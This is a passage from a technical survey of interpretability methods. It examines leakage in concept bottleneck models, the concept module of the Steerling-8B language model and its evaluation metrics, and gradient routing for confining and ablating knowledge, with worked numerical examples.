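In sequential training, g produces the gap between the scores by accident, and f uses it. In joint training, the task loss also trains g to create the gap. With f as above, lowering the score of a species B photograph from 0.62 to 0.58 reduces its task loss from 2.13 to 0.13 and raises its concept loss by only 0.067. At λ = 0.01, the weight that Koh and colleagues chose for birds, that increase adds less than 0.001 to the joint loss. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which first reported leakage in jointly trained models, used the same bird and knee tasks and the same values of λ as Koh and colleagues.

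### Irrelevant concepts that still predict the label

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that keeping the task loss away from the concept predictor is not enough to prevent leakage. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values allowed no better than 50% accuracy, but the label predictor reached 69%.

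This happens because an image's score for "is a 4" still depends on how much it resembles a 4. Across the images, that score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the digits vary, and this direction alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Concepts don't even have to be meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the space of images with random planes and used the side each image fell on as a concept. They again had the model classify digits as odd or even, this time using only 0, 1, 6 and 7, and compared soft scores with hard values of 0 or 1.

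| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that used the pixels directly reached 99%. High accuracy through a large bottleneck is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives the general reason. If flat boundaries can separate the classes in a d-dimensional space, a number of random concepts proportional to d will usually keep the classes separable, because together the concepts retain most of the original coordinates.

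In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was true when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. They gave a jointly trained model neurons for only two of the concepts. Knowing the true values of those two allows at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and otherwise the label is equally likely to be true or false. The model exceeded 90%, so the neurons named after those two concepts must also have carried information about the third. Adding an extra unnamed neuron did not reliably remove that information from the named ones.

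*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a newer test that trains models on shuffled concept labels. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should then fall to chance (10% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100). A hard bottleneck stayed at or near chance. A label-free bottleneck, whose concept scores come from a pretrained image-and-text model, remained almost as accurate as with the correct labels. When researchers gave models trained on the correct labels the true value of every concept, the hard bottleneck improved and the label-free one got much worse.

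Hard values passed the shuffled-label test but failed the random-plane test. These results are compatible because a random plane divides the images in a consistent way, while shuffled labels have no consistent relation to the images. Each hard value from a random plane therefore gives some information about an image, and a hundred of them together give a lot. Rounding removes the extra information in a score, but a large set of concepts can still jointly identify the input.

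### Predicting a concept and encoding only that concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards zⱼ, the designated location for concept cⱼ, for containing enough information to recover cⱼ, but has no term for anything else zⱼ contains. zⱼ could even encode the entire image and still have a perfect concept loss. Of the four tests set out earlier, the loss covers whether the concept is in its place but not whether anything else is there too.

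Their remedy adds an information-bottleneck penalty, which reduces I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the location carries about the input once the concept's value is known:

L = task loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

Here p(zⱼ | x) is the distribution of the location's value given the image, and q(zⱼ | cⱼ) is a distribution that depends only on the concept. KL measures how far one distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no concept, q is centred on 3 if the concept is present and on −3 if it is absent. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each location, and the KL term then equals half the squared distance between the location's mean value and the centre of q.

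For the two species with black wings, the penalty pulls both photographs towards the same target of 3. Before squashing to the 0–1 range, the raw values behind the scores 0.62 and 0.58 differ by only 0.17. Given the size of the noise, even the best guess would identify the species just 53% of the time. The network could raise this to 84% by moving the two values apart to 2 and 4, but each photograph would then incur a penalty of γ/2, so a small γ discourages leakage without ruling it out.

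To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some image properties off the concept list and checked how much each model's internal representation revealed about them beyond what the listed concepts already implied. A value of 0% means the representation revealed nothing more. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the other three datasets contain photographs.

| Dataset | Leakage, no concept loss | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, standard bottleneck | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
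|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed all the measured leakage and most of the accuracy. A hard-valued design scored 24.2% and 29.7% on the same two sets, so the listed concepts can support roughly that much accuracy, and nearly all the standard bottleneck's accuracy above that level came from leakage. Very little leakage is needed for high accuracy, since the Shapes3D model with the weakest penalty leaked only 2.5% and still classified every object correctly.

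The penalty worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by more than three points and left nearly all the leakage in place. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. Corrections also became more reliable. In standard bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error, while models with a weak or medium penalty generally responded best.

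### Hard values and independent training

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes the trade-off in most remedies. Training the label predictor on soft probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the concepts and makes corrections to them less effective. The cleanest alternative combines hard values with independent training. The label predictor then never trains on probabilities such as 0.62 and 0.58, so it cannot learn to use the difference between them.

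Hard bottlenecks reduce accuracy. In a comparison in *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a hard bottleneck identified 70.8% of birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard bottleneck and 82.5% for an unrestricted network. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to incomplete concept lists, and add a residual channel for whatever the named concepts miss. They also predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that a residual channel gains accuracy by sacrificing interpretability and reliable correction. Koh and colleagues had raised the same concern. If the channel also carries information about bone spurs, changing the spur score no longer changes all of the model's information about spurs.

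### Concept embeddings

*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) gives each concept a whole vector instead of one number. The network computes two vectors from the image, one for the concept being present and one for its being absent, and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

vector for the concept = p × v(present) + (1 − p) × v(absent)

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0. The training procedure makes such corrections at random so that the label predictor learns to respond to them. In the comparison by He and colleagues, this design scored 79.9% on birds, close to the unrestricted network's score.

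Much of that accuracy may come from leakage. Both vectors depend on the image, so v(present) can still encode the bird's species after a user sets p to 1. On CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues measured 27.2% leakage in concept embedding models, more than in a network with no concept loss. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. It found 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a standard bottleneck. *V-CEM* (2025) found that embedding models respond less well than its own variant to corrections on inputs unlike the training data.

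Low leakage scores can also be misleading. An energy-based design scored only 0.002 in *Measuring What Matters*, partly because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. When Almudévar and colleagues examined the whole representation of an energy-based model on Shapes3D, they found 47.1% leakage, slightly more than in the network without concepts.

### The case for allowing leakage

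*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be inaccurate. The paper calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the concept list while each concept's own information stays in a part of the model that a user can change.

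To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second task loss, computed after setting every named concept to its true value. Because the named neurons are always right in that calculation, the label predictor can most easily reduce the loss by taking the concepts from them and everything else from the unnamed neurons. In an experiment on birds with only 22 named concepts and 500 additional unnamed neurons, the model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and responded better to corrections. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted neurons were the same as in the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss. Two independent models trained with different random seeds shared 4.5.

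This is good evidence that leakage and effective correction can coexist, but weaker evidence that the model can be understood through its concepts. The gap of nearly 26 points means that at least a quarter of the answers were right for reasons outside the 22 named concepts, and 500 small weights can have more combined effect than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a leak-free model would explain no more and would be wrong far more often. That is persuasive for a user who wants to correct a bird classifier, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know that a concept is absent from the rest of the network, because nothing in the added loss stops the unnamed neurons from holding a second copy of it.

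### Separating the stages with text

Some recent designs use words to connect the two stages. In *Chat-CBM*, He and colleagues train the concept and label predictors independently, then pass the names of all concepts that score above 0.5 to a frozen language model, which picks from a shortlist of species supplied by the label predictor. This raised accuracy in identifying bird species from 75.2% to 81.5% and let users mention features that were not on the concept list, such as a crest on the forehead.

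*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the list of concepts. A frozen image-and-text model writes several captions for each image, a filter replaces class names with neutral words such as "the object", and a separate text classifier predicts the label from the captions alone. The system reached 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on a bird dataset, but only 84.2% on a flower dataset where several older bottlenecks exceeded 94%.

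Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction. The label loss cannot reshape the captions, and the label predictor receives no soft scores. But the captioner may recognise a species and then describe what that species usually looks like, and a filter for species names would not catch this. Their correction test has a similar weakness, because they had to know the true class to choose the correction. They inserted a phrase typical of that class into the captions of often-misclassified classes, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points.

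The design also does not assign each concept a designated location. The intermediate caption is readable, but a phrase about wing colour can appear anywhere in it, and researchers identify the influential phrases only after training.

### Concepts labelled by machines

Labelling 112 attributes by hand is expensive, so many newer bottlenecks take their concept labels from vision-language models, which relate images to text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones and found that quality varied widely. On birds, the object detector Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. The best labeller reached 69% and 67% on celebrity faces, and 32% and 30% on computer-generated shapes. The low scores on shapes are probably due to unfamiliar images rather than difficult concepts,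 since the attributes were mostly basic colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suggest that larger labelling models might do better.

Poor concept labels often had little effect on final accuracy. Debole and colleagues scored leakage from 0 to 1, based on how much better the final label can be predicted from the model's concepts than from the true ones. On the shapes, a label-free bottleneck scored 0.96 for its final answers, close to the 0.99 of a bottleneck with human labels, although its concepts were far less accurate. Its leakage was 0.64, compared with 0.18 for the human-labelled model. On faces, a bottleneck labelled by Grounding DINO scored 0.98 for its answers and 0.92 for leakage. Birds were an exception, as the machine-labelled models leaked almost nothing while the human-labelled one had a leakage score of 0.10.

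Machine labels also make correction harder. According to He and colleagues, similarity scores from CLIP, the most common labeller, are noisy and activate many concepts at once, so a user can hardly tell which ones to change. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model only to judge which images are alike, and spreads expert labels from a small set of images to similar ones. With experts labelling as little as 1% of the data, its concepts were more accurate than those of bottlenecks that relied on machine labels alone.

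## How are named concepts built into language models?

A language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, in text on any subject, so a list of named concepts for it will inevitably leave out more than one for a bird classifier. Developers add a residual channel beside the named concepts to carry the information the list leaves out.

Ismail and colleagues built named concepts into their concept bottleneck generative models in 2024. According to Madsen and colleagues, part of the network's internal state holds labelled concepts and an unsupervised channel holds the rest. An orthogonality loss pushes the two towards perpendicular directions to discourage the channel from duplicating the labelled concepts.

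Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built text classifiers and text generators with a layer whose individual neurons learn named concepts. For a dataset of news articles, the concepts include world, sport, business and technology news. An earlier text bottleneck relied on GPT-4 to label concepts. Sun and colleagues' method doesn't, and it can handle datasets of more than 500,000 texts. They also use adversarial training to keep concepts out of the residual channel: a detector is trained to find the concepts in the channel, and the channel is trained to make the detector fail. If this succeeds, it shows only that this detector can't find the concepts, and a different one still might. Gao and colleagues group the design with Havasi and colleagues' residual channel, as designs that give up some interpretability to gain capability.

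Guide Labs applied the idea on a much larger scale in Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters released in February 2026. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to predict them. To write, it starts with a block of 64 hidden tokens, fills them in one by one in order of confidence, and moves on to the next block. Its developers, Madsen and colleagues, chose this approach partly because concepts tend to span several tokens, but they also trained ordinary left-to-right models with the same concept layer.

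### Labelling over a trillion tokens

No existing concept list was broad enough for general text, so Madsen and colleagues built one from the training data:

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code.
2. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, wrote 10 to 15 free-form tags for each chunk. A passage about finding rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "streaks". This produced 14 million distinct tags.
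3. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, putting "missing pet" and "missing dog" together, for example. They dropped about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had Mistral name the others, and merged near-duplicates. About 33,606 concepts remained.
4. They added short fixed lists of about 80 tones, 38 demographic references and 8 alignment-relevant categories, for a total of 33,732 known concepts.
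5. They trained a smaller model on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and used it to label the full corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The list mostly covers subject matter, and 38% of its labels are in science. Only eight labels directly concern alignment, which limits how useful the model's named concepts are for safety monitoring.

The labels also fit the text only loosely. On new chunks, the smaller model's labels averaged 2.94 out of 5 for relevance, where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means it is weakly present. The judge was Mistral-Small-3.1, which had also written the tags and concept names. People rated small samples from the earlier steps about 0.4 points higher than the judge did, so the judge doesn't appear to have been lenient.

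The evidence for the concept names is better. Nine people saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the names. They rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters gave the machine-written names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This supports the names as descriptions of those word lists, but the comparison did not test whether the names were assigned to the right chunks.

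### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B's 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token position. An ordinary model multiplies h by an output matrix to get a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B has a concept module between these two steps.

Each known concept has an embedding Kᵢ, which is a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. A small network called the known head reads h and gives each concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. A second head does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, three times as many, which have embeddings Uⱼ and activations uⱼ but no names or labels. The module then computes three parts:

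- the known part, k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ
- the unknown part, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ
- the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û

It passes their sum, h̄ = k̂ + û + ε, to the output matrix. If W_y is the row of that matrix for token y, the token's logit is

ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Each concept's designated location is one activation and one embedding. The developer assigns each pair to a concept, and training determines the embedding's direction. In the final model, only the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unknown ones contribute at each position, so a logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

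Suppose that h has only two numbers and W_y is (1, 2) for the word "pathogen". Virology has the embedding (2, 0) and an activation of 0.5, and formal tone has the embedding (0, 1) and an activation of 0.8.

| Part | Vector | Term in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| Formal tone | (0, 0.8) | 1.6 |
| Unknown part | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 |
| Residual | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |
| Sum | (1.3, 0.8) | 2.9 |

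These terms explain the score of one word, but the model's choice depends on how that score compares with others. If "germ" has the row (1, −0.5), its logit is 0.9, and virology again contributes 1.0. Virology therefore doesn't favour "pathogen" over "germ". Formal tone contributes 1.6 to "pathogen" and −0.4 to "germ", which accounts for the whole gap of 2.0 because the differences in the unknown part and the residual cancel. Madsen and colleagues rank concepts by their contribution to the tokens the model produced, so a high-ranking concept may have supported the alternatives just as strongly.

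The decomposition is exact because the output step is linear. In any language model with a linear output step, we could split h into an arbitrary vector and a residual, and their contributions would add up exactly to the logit. Exactness is therefore not evidence that a part represents the concept it is named after. It also applies only to the last step of the calculation. The 32 layers that compute h are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

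### Four losses and a substitution

Whether the parts deserve their names depends on training, which minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights.

The language modelling loss is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct hidden token, computed from h̄.

The concept loss compares the known activations with the labels. Because a label applies to a whole chunk, the loss first combines the activations k₁, k₂ and so on of one concept at the chunk's hidden tokens:

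chunk activation = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

The chunk activation is the probability that the concept appears at least once, if each token's activation is treated as an independent probability. One strong activation can satisfy a positive label, but so can many weak ones. With 150 hidden tokens, an activation of just 0.01 at each gives a chunk activation of 0.78. The loss therefore provides little information about which words express the concept. It also treats every unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling process never checked for absence.

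The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match h − k̂*, the part of the hidden state h that the true labels leave unexplained. Here k̂* is the known part with every labelled concept set to 1 and every other concept set to 0. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts, which discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the named ones. In pretraining, both losses update only the unknown head, so they fit the unknown part without changing the hidden state.

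Madsen and colleagues write that the residual is zero when the unknown part reaches its target, but this also requires the predicted activations to match the labels. In the worked example, if both concepts have positive labels, k̂* is (2, 1) and the unknown part's target is (−0.7, −0.2). Reaching that target would leave a residual of (1.0, 0.2), which is the missing half of virology and the missing fifth of formal tone. The concept loss allows such gaps because it requires a concept to be active only somewhere in the chunk, while the reconstruction target is computed as if the concept were active everywhere in it. The residual can therefore contain part of a named concept. In mid-training, a shorter second phase, Madsen and colleagues added a penalty on covariance between the residual and the known part, which should reduce this overlap.

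Both heads are unreliable early in training, so Madsen and colleagues often replace the heads' output with the ideal version, a technique called teacher forcing. At first, k̂* always replaces the known part and h − k̂* the unknown part. The replacement rate for the known part falls to 50% by the middle of pretraining, and the rate for the unknown part falls to 50% by the end. During mid-training, the model moves to relying entirely on its own predictions, as it must when it is used without labels. Like independent training, teacher forcing is partly meant to limit concept leakage.

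### Is it a bottleneck?

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept module as an architectural bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the algebra does not support this. The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so k̂, û and the residual always add up to h. In an appendix, Madsen and colleagues write that this sum, h̄, equals h "identically".

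In normal use, then, the output matrix receives the same input as it would without the module. If both heads gave every concept an activation of zero, the residual in the worked example would grow to (1.3, 0.8), but the logit would still be 2.9. The logit would also stay the same if the heads confused virology with cookery. Any constraint has to come from training, which can make h̄ differ from h or give the parts meaning in several ways.

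The main technique is dropout on the residual, which randomly sets some of its values to zero during training. If the whole residual disappeared in the worked example, the logit would be 3.0 instead of 2.9, and a larger residual would make a larger difference. The model can then lower its language modelling loss by putting useful information in the concept parts. The dropout rate was 0.1 in pretraining and 0.3 in mid-training, so most residual values remained available at each step. Without dropout or substitution, an equal and opposite change in the residual would cancel a change in the known part, and the language modelling loss would not favour one split over another.

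Teacher forcing adds less of a constraint than it might seem to. When it replaces both parts, as it always does at the start, their sum k̂* + (h − k̂*) is still h. The concept loss constrains the known activations but does not require the model to rely on them.

A real bottleneck would have no residual. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it in a smaller model, but kept it because capability fell too much. Even without the residual, predictions could have passed through the unknown concepts, which nobody has named in advance. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs interprets these concepts after training by checking which vocabulary tokens each embedding favours most. This is post-hoc interpretability, although it starts from components that training has already separated.

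The residual also determines whether an edit works. Suppose a user sets the virology activation to zero:

| Edit | Residual | State passed on | Logit for "pathogen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, −0.1) | (1.3, 0.8) | 2.9 |
| Virology set to 0, residual recomputed | (1.1, −0.1) | (1.3, 0.8) | 2.9 |
| Virology set to 0, residual held fixed | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.9 |

If the software recomputes the residual after the edit, the residual restores everything the user removed. Holding the residual fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.0, as the decomposition predicts, but the edit does not remove virology information in the unknown part or the residual. The edit also acts after the last transformer layer, so it can affect how the model processes other positions only by changing which tokens the model generates. Madsen and colleagues mostly steer the model by adding a concept's direction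 to the hidden state inside the transformer instead. This changes h itself, so the residual does not cancel it.

A forum post about the *Steerling-8B* release compares the module to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active features. It objects that training these features to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts do not cause its decisions. The objection is right about ordinary use, where removing the module would leave every answer unchanged. It is too strong in general, because residual dropout creates some training pressure to put useful information in the concept parts, and changing a named concept while the residual is fixed does change the output.

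### What the four metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues evaluate the module with four metrics, two of which reuse training losses on new text.

**Concept loss** measures how well the known head predicts the right labels. Steerling-8B scores 0.002, averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in its own evaluation. At that rate, a predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also score about 0.002. The published figure has too few decimal places to show how much better Steerling-8B does than this predictor.

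**Concept independence loss** measures covariance between the known and unknown parts, and lower is better. Madsen and colleagues argue that a linear measure is appropriate because the output step is linear, but two quantities can have zero covariance and still be closely related. For example, an unknown concept could be active whenever formal tone is at 0 or 1 and inactive whenever it is at 0.5. The score also depends on the size of the vectors. Doubling both parts multiplies it by 16, so the mid-trained model's score of 1.5 is hard to interpret on its own. The metric also doesn't detect leakage within a named concept if the unknown part does not vary with the leaked information.

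**Concept contribution** measures how much of a logit comes from the concept module rather than the residual:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the worked example, the metric is (2.6 + 0.4) / (2.6 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 3.0/3.1, or 97%. This includes unknown concepts, and the named concepts alone supply 2.6/3.1, or 84%. The mid-trained model averages 87.6% on the metric, but the share supplied by named concepts can't be determined from this average.

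Another problem is that the score uses absolute values, so terms that cancel each other still count in full. If the known part contributed 10, the unknown part −10 and the residual 2.9, the score would be 20/22.9, or 87%, even though the residual supplied the entire net logit. The score can also change when the model's computation does not. In the earlier example, if the unknown part equals its reconstruction target, the terms become 2.6, −1.1 and 1.4. They still add up to 2.9, but the score drops from 97% to 73%.

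Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports a contribution of over 84% and links this to control, because editing concepts should change the output if predictions really flow through them. But a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for edits to change the output. If the residual is held fixed, editing any concept with a non-zero term changes the logit, even when the overall score is low, but if the residual is recomputed, no edit changes it. It would be more informative to report the named concepts' share separately and measure how much the model's predictions worsen without the other two parts.

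**Known concept alignment** measures whether a concept's embedding raises the logits of suitable words. For each sampled concept, Madsen and colleagues find the tokens whose logits its embedding raises most, then have Mistral-Small-3.1 rate from 1 to 5 how well they match the concept's name and description. For "academic publishers", words such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" would count as relevant. The mid-trained model averages 3.77, where 4 means the tokens mostly fit. This is the most direct evidence that the named embeddings have the right meaning, though it does not test whether they are active at the right time.

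This alignment emerged even though no pretraining loss explicitly links an embedding to particular words. Teacher forcing appears to be responsible for much of it. In a smaller model, alignment reached about 3.7 when true labels continued to replace half of the known predictions, but stalled near 2.6 when the replacement rate fell to zero. A plausible explanation is that under teacher forcing, a chunk can update a concept's embedding through the known part only if it carries that concept's label, while under the model's own predictions, chunks where the concept is wrongly active also update it. Mid-training included a loss that trains embeddings to favour suitable words, but alignment was already 3.73 before that phase.

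Madsen and colleagues also argue that fixing the concept list in advance makes explanations comparable between training runs, because every run uses the same named variables. The same name could still stand for somewhat different things in different runs. Shani (2026) argues in *From Found to Designed* that researchers still need criteria for telling a concept that a model really encodes from a feature that merely correlates with it. One possible test is to retrain from a different random starting point and check whether the same representation returns. Researchers have mainly applied such tests to features found after training, and Shani proposes extending them to concept bottlenecks.

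## How can training confine knowledge to chosen parameters?

Setting Steerling-8B's virology activation to zero would not remove whatever its transformer layers have learned about viruses. To make that knowledge removable, a developer has to control which parameters learn it. Gradient routing does this by limiting which parts of the network each training example can update.

### One masked update

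Cloud and colleagues pass the activations of a chosen layer through one extra line of code during training:

output = mask × act + (1 − mask) × detached act

The detached copy has the same value as act, but the software treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The two terms add up to act, so the forward pass stays the same. In the backward pass only the first term carries a gradient, so each activation receives its usual gradient times the mask. The mask is usually 1 or 0, but a negative value reverses the gradient, which pushes the weights towards a worse prediction.

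Consider a network with two hidden neurons. A weight u scales the input, w₁ and w₂ carry the result to the neurons, and v₁ and v₂ carry the neurons' values to the output. For an input of 1, the prediction is u × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂). The target is 2, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. Neuron 1 is the designated location, so a routed example has a mask of 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2.

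| | Before | After an unrouted example | After a routed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| w₁ (to neuron 1) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| w₂ (to neuron 2) | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| v₁ (from neuron 1) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| v₂ (from neuron 2) | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Prediction | 1 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| Prediction without neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

If we delete neuron 1 after the unrouted example, the prediction is 0.69, so the rest of the network has learned a good deal from that example. After the routed example, the prediction is 0.55, much closer to the original 0.5. The remaining difference comes from u and v₂. The gradient for v₂ depends on neuron 2's value, which the mask does not change, and u still receives a gradient through neuron 1.

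### Splitting digits and placing a word

The handwritten-digit experiment shows how much routing can depend on additional training penalties. Cloud and colleagues routed each group of digits to its own half of the encoding, and also penalised large values in the encoding and any correlation between the halves. The table gives the average error per pixel for the extra decoder, which received only the second half. If the method works, this decoder should reconstruct 5 to 9 well and 0 to 4 badly.

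| Training | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing, no penalties, a separate main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties, no routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing or penalties, trained on 5 to 9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Neither routing nor the penalties alone produced the split. As the last row shows, a network trained on one group of digits also encodes the other, presumably because the strokes that make up a 5 or an 8 also describe a 2. Routing is therefore insufficient, since it limits which examples shape a location but not which inputs the location can respond to. With both routing and the penalties, Cloud and colleagues could give each of the ten digits its own part of the encoding. The same method also split the classes of CIFAR-100, a photograph dataset, but accuracy fell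 significantly.

In the 303-million-parameter language model, the "California" coordinate was hard to confine to California. The tokens aligned with it included other US states and, further down the list, "Japan", "Brazil", "NASA" and "villain". When Cloud and colleagues steered the model by adding −30 to the coordinate after layer 10, four of five sample texts mentioned California, and some of those also discussed US states in general. The fifth described the nervous system. Steering with the coordinate can therefore make the model write about California, but it also brings up related places.

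### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge by combining routing with deletion. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter transformer trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The stories to be forgotten were all those containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about 20% of the total.

1. Expand: they added 64 MLP neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.
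2. Route: they trained the model from scratch on all the stories. On tokens typical of forget stories, they reduced or reversed learning in the original parts of those five layers, while the new neurons learned normally. "Tree" got the full mask of −0.75, "bird" a milder one, and "the" none.
3. Ablate: they deleted the new neurons and repaired the damage by fine-tuning on 64 retain stories, usually for no more than two steps.

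A control model went through the same steps without routing. Deleting its extra neurons had a negligible effect, so the routing was responsible for what deletion removed from the routed model.

Cloud and colleagues compared the method with three others. Data filtering retrains the model from scratch without the labelled forget stories. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) starts from a model trained on everything and corrupts its activations on forget stories while preserving them on retain stories. DEMix, a domain-expert design, replaces each MLP block with two, one that processes only labelled forget stories and one that processes everything else. The developer deletes the first block after training.

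They also varied how many forget stories had labels, treating unlabelled ones as retain data. For each method, they measured how much the forget loss rose and how much of that increase remained after retraining on 64 forget stories.

Whenever labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate raised the forget loss more than any other method, both before and after retraining. It beat data filtering because the filtered model still trained on every unlabelled forget story. Domain experts did worst. Unless every forget story had a label, deleting the forget expert lowered the forget loss, because the other expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forget stories.

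The methods ranked differently when the labels were complete. RMU raised the forget loss most at first, but retraining reversed most of the increase, and data filtering resisted retraining best. Expand-Route-Ablate resisted retraining about as well as RMU after a correction for its general loss of quality, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

The general loss of quality was substantial and grew with the amount of data routed. In sample stories from versions trained on more text, the ablated model wrote about "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty" after a prompt unrelated to trees. When the prompt mentioned an oak tree, the ablated model's sentences were incoherent, while the filtered model wrote a fluent story in which the tree was a character named Bob who shopped for thread. A high forget loss after ablation can therefore reflect damaged language as well as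 missing knowledge.

The damage also appeared in a 0.7-billion-parameter model in which Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine". Ablation raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology texts (by 1.69), and the removal became selective only after further fine-tuning.

### Why unlabelled data can end up in the right place

Training on labelled forget data can remove more knowledge than discarding that data. Cloud and colleagues explain this through absorption, in which routed examples create features in the designated location that also help predict related unlabelled examples. This lowers the error on the unlabelled examples, which weakens the training signal that would teach the rest of the network the same features.

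In the two-neuron network, every weight's update is proportional to the error. Suppose routed examples have raised neuron 1's contribution to 1.5 while neuron 2's remains 0.5. The prediction then equals the target of 2, so an unlabelled example of the same kind changes no weights, even though no mask applies to it. If a filter had discarded the labelled examples, both contributions would still be 0.5, and the unlabelled example would train both neurons.

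This also explains why domain experts fail. The forget expert is switched off for unlabelled forget stories, so it cannot reduce the error on them, and the other expert has to learn the material.

Absorption could be useful because complete labels are expensive and accurate ones are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of hazardous texts, but fewer than half of the texts it flags are hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would keep more useful text but let more hazardous text through. With absorption, a developer could label only the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones in the training data.

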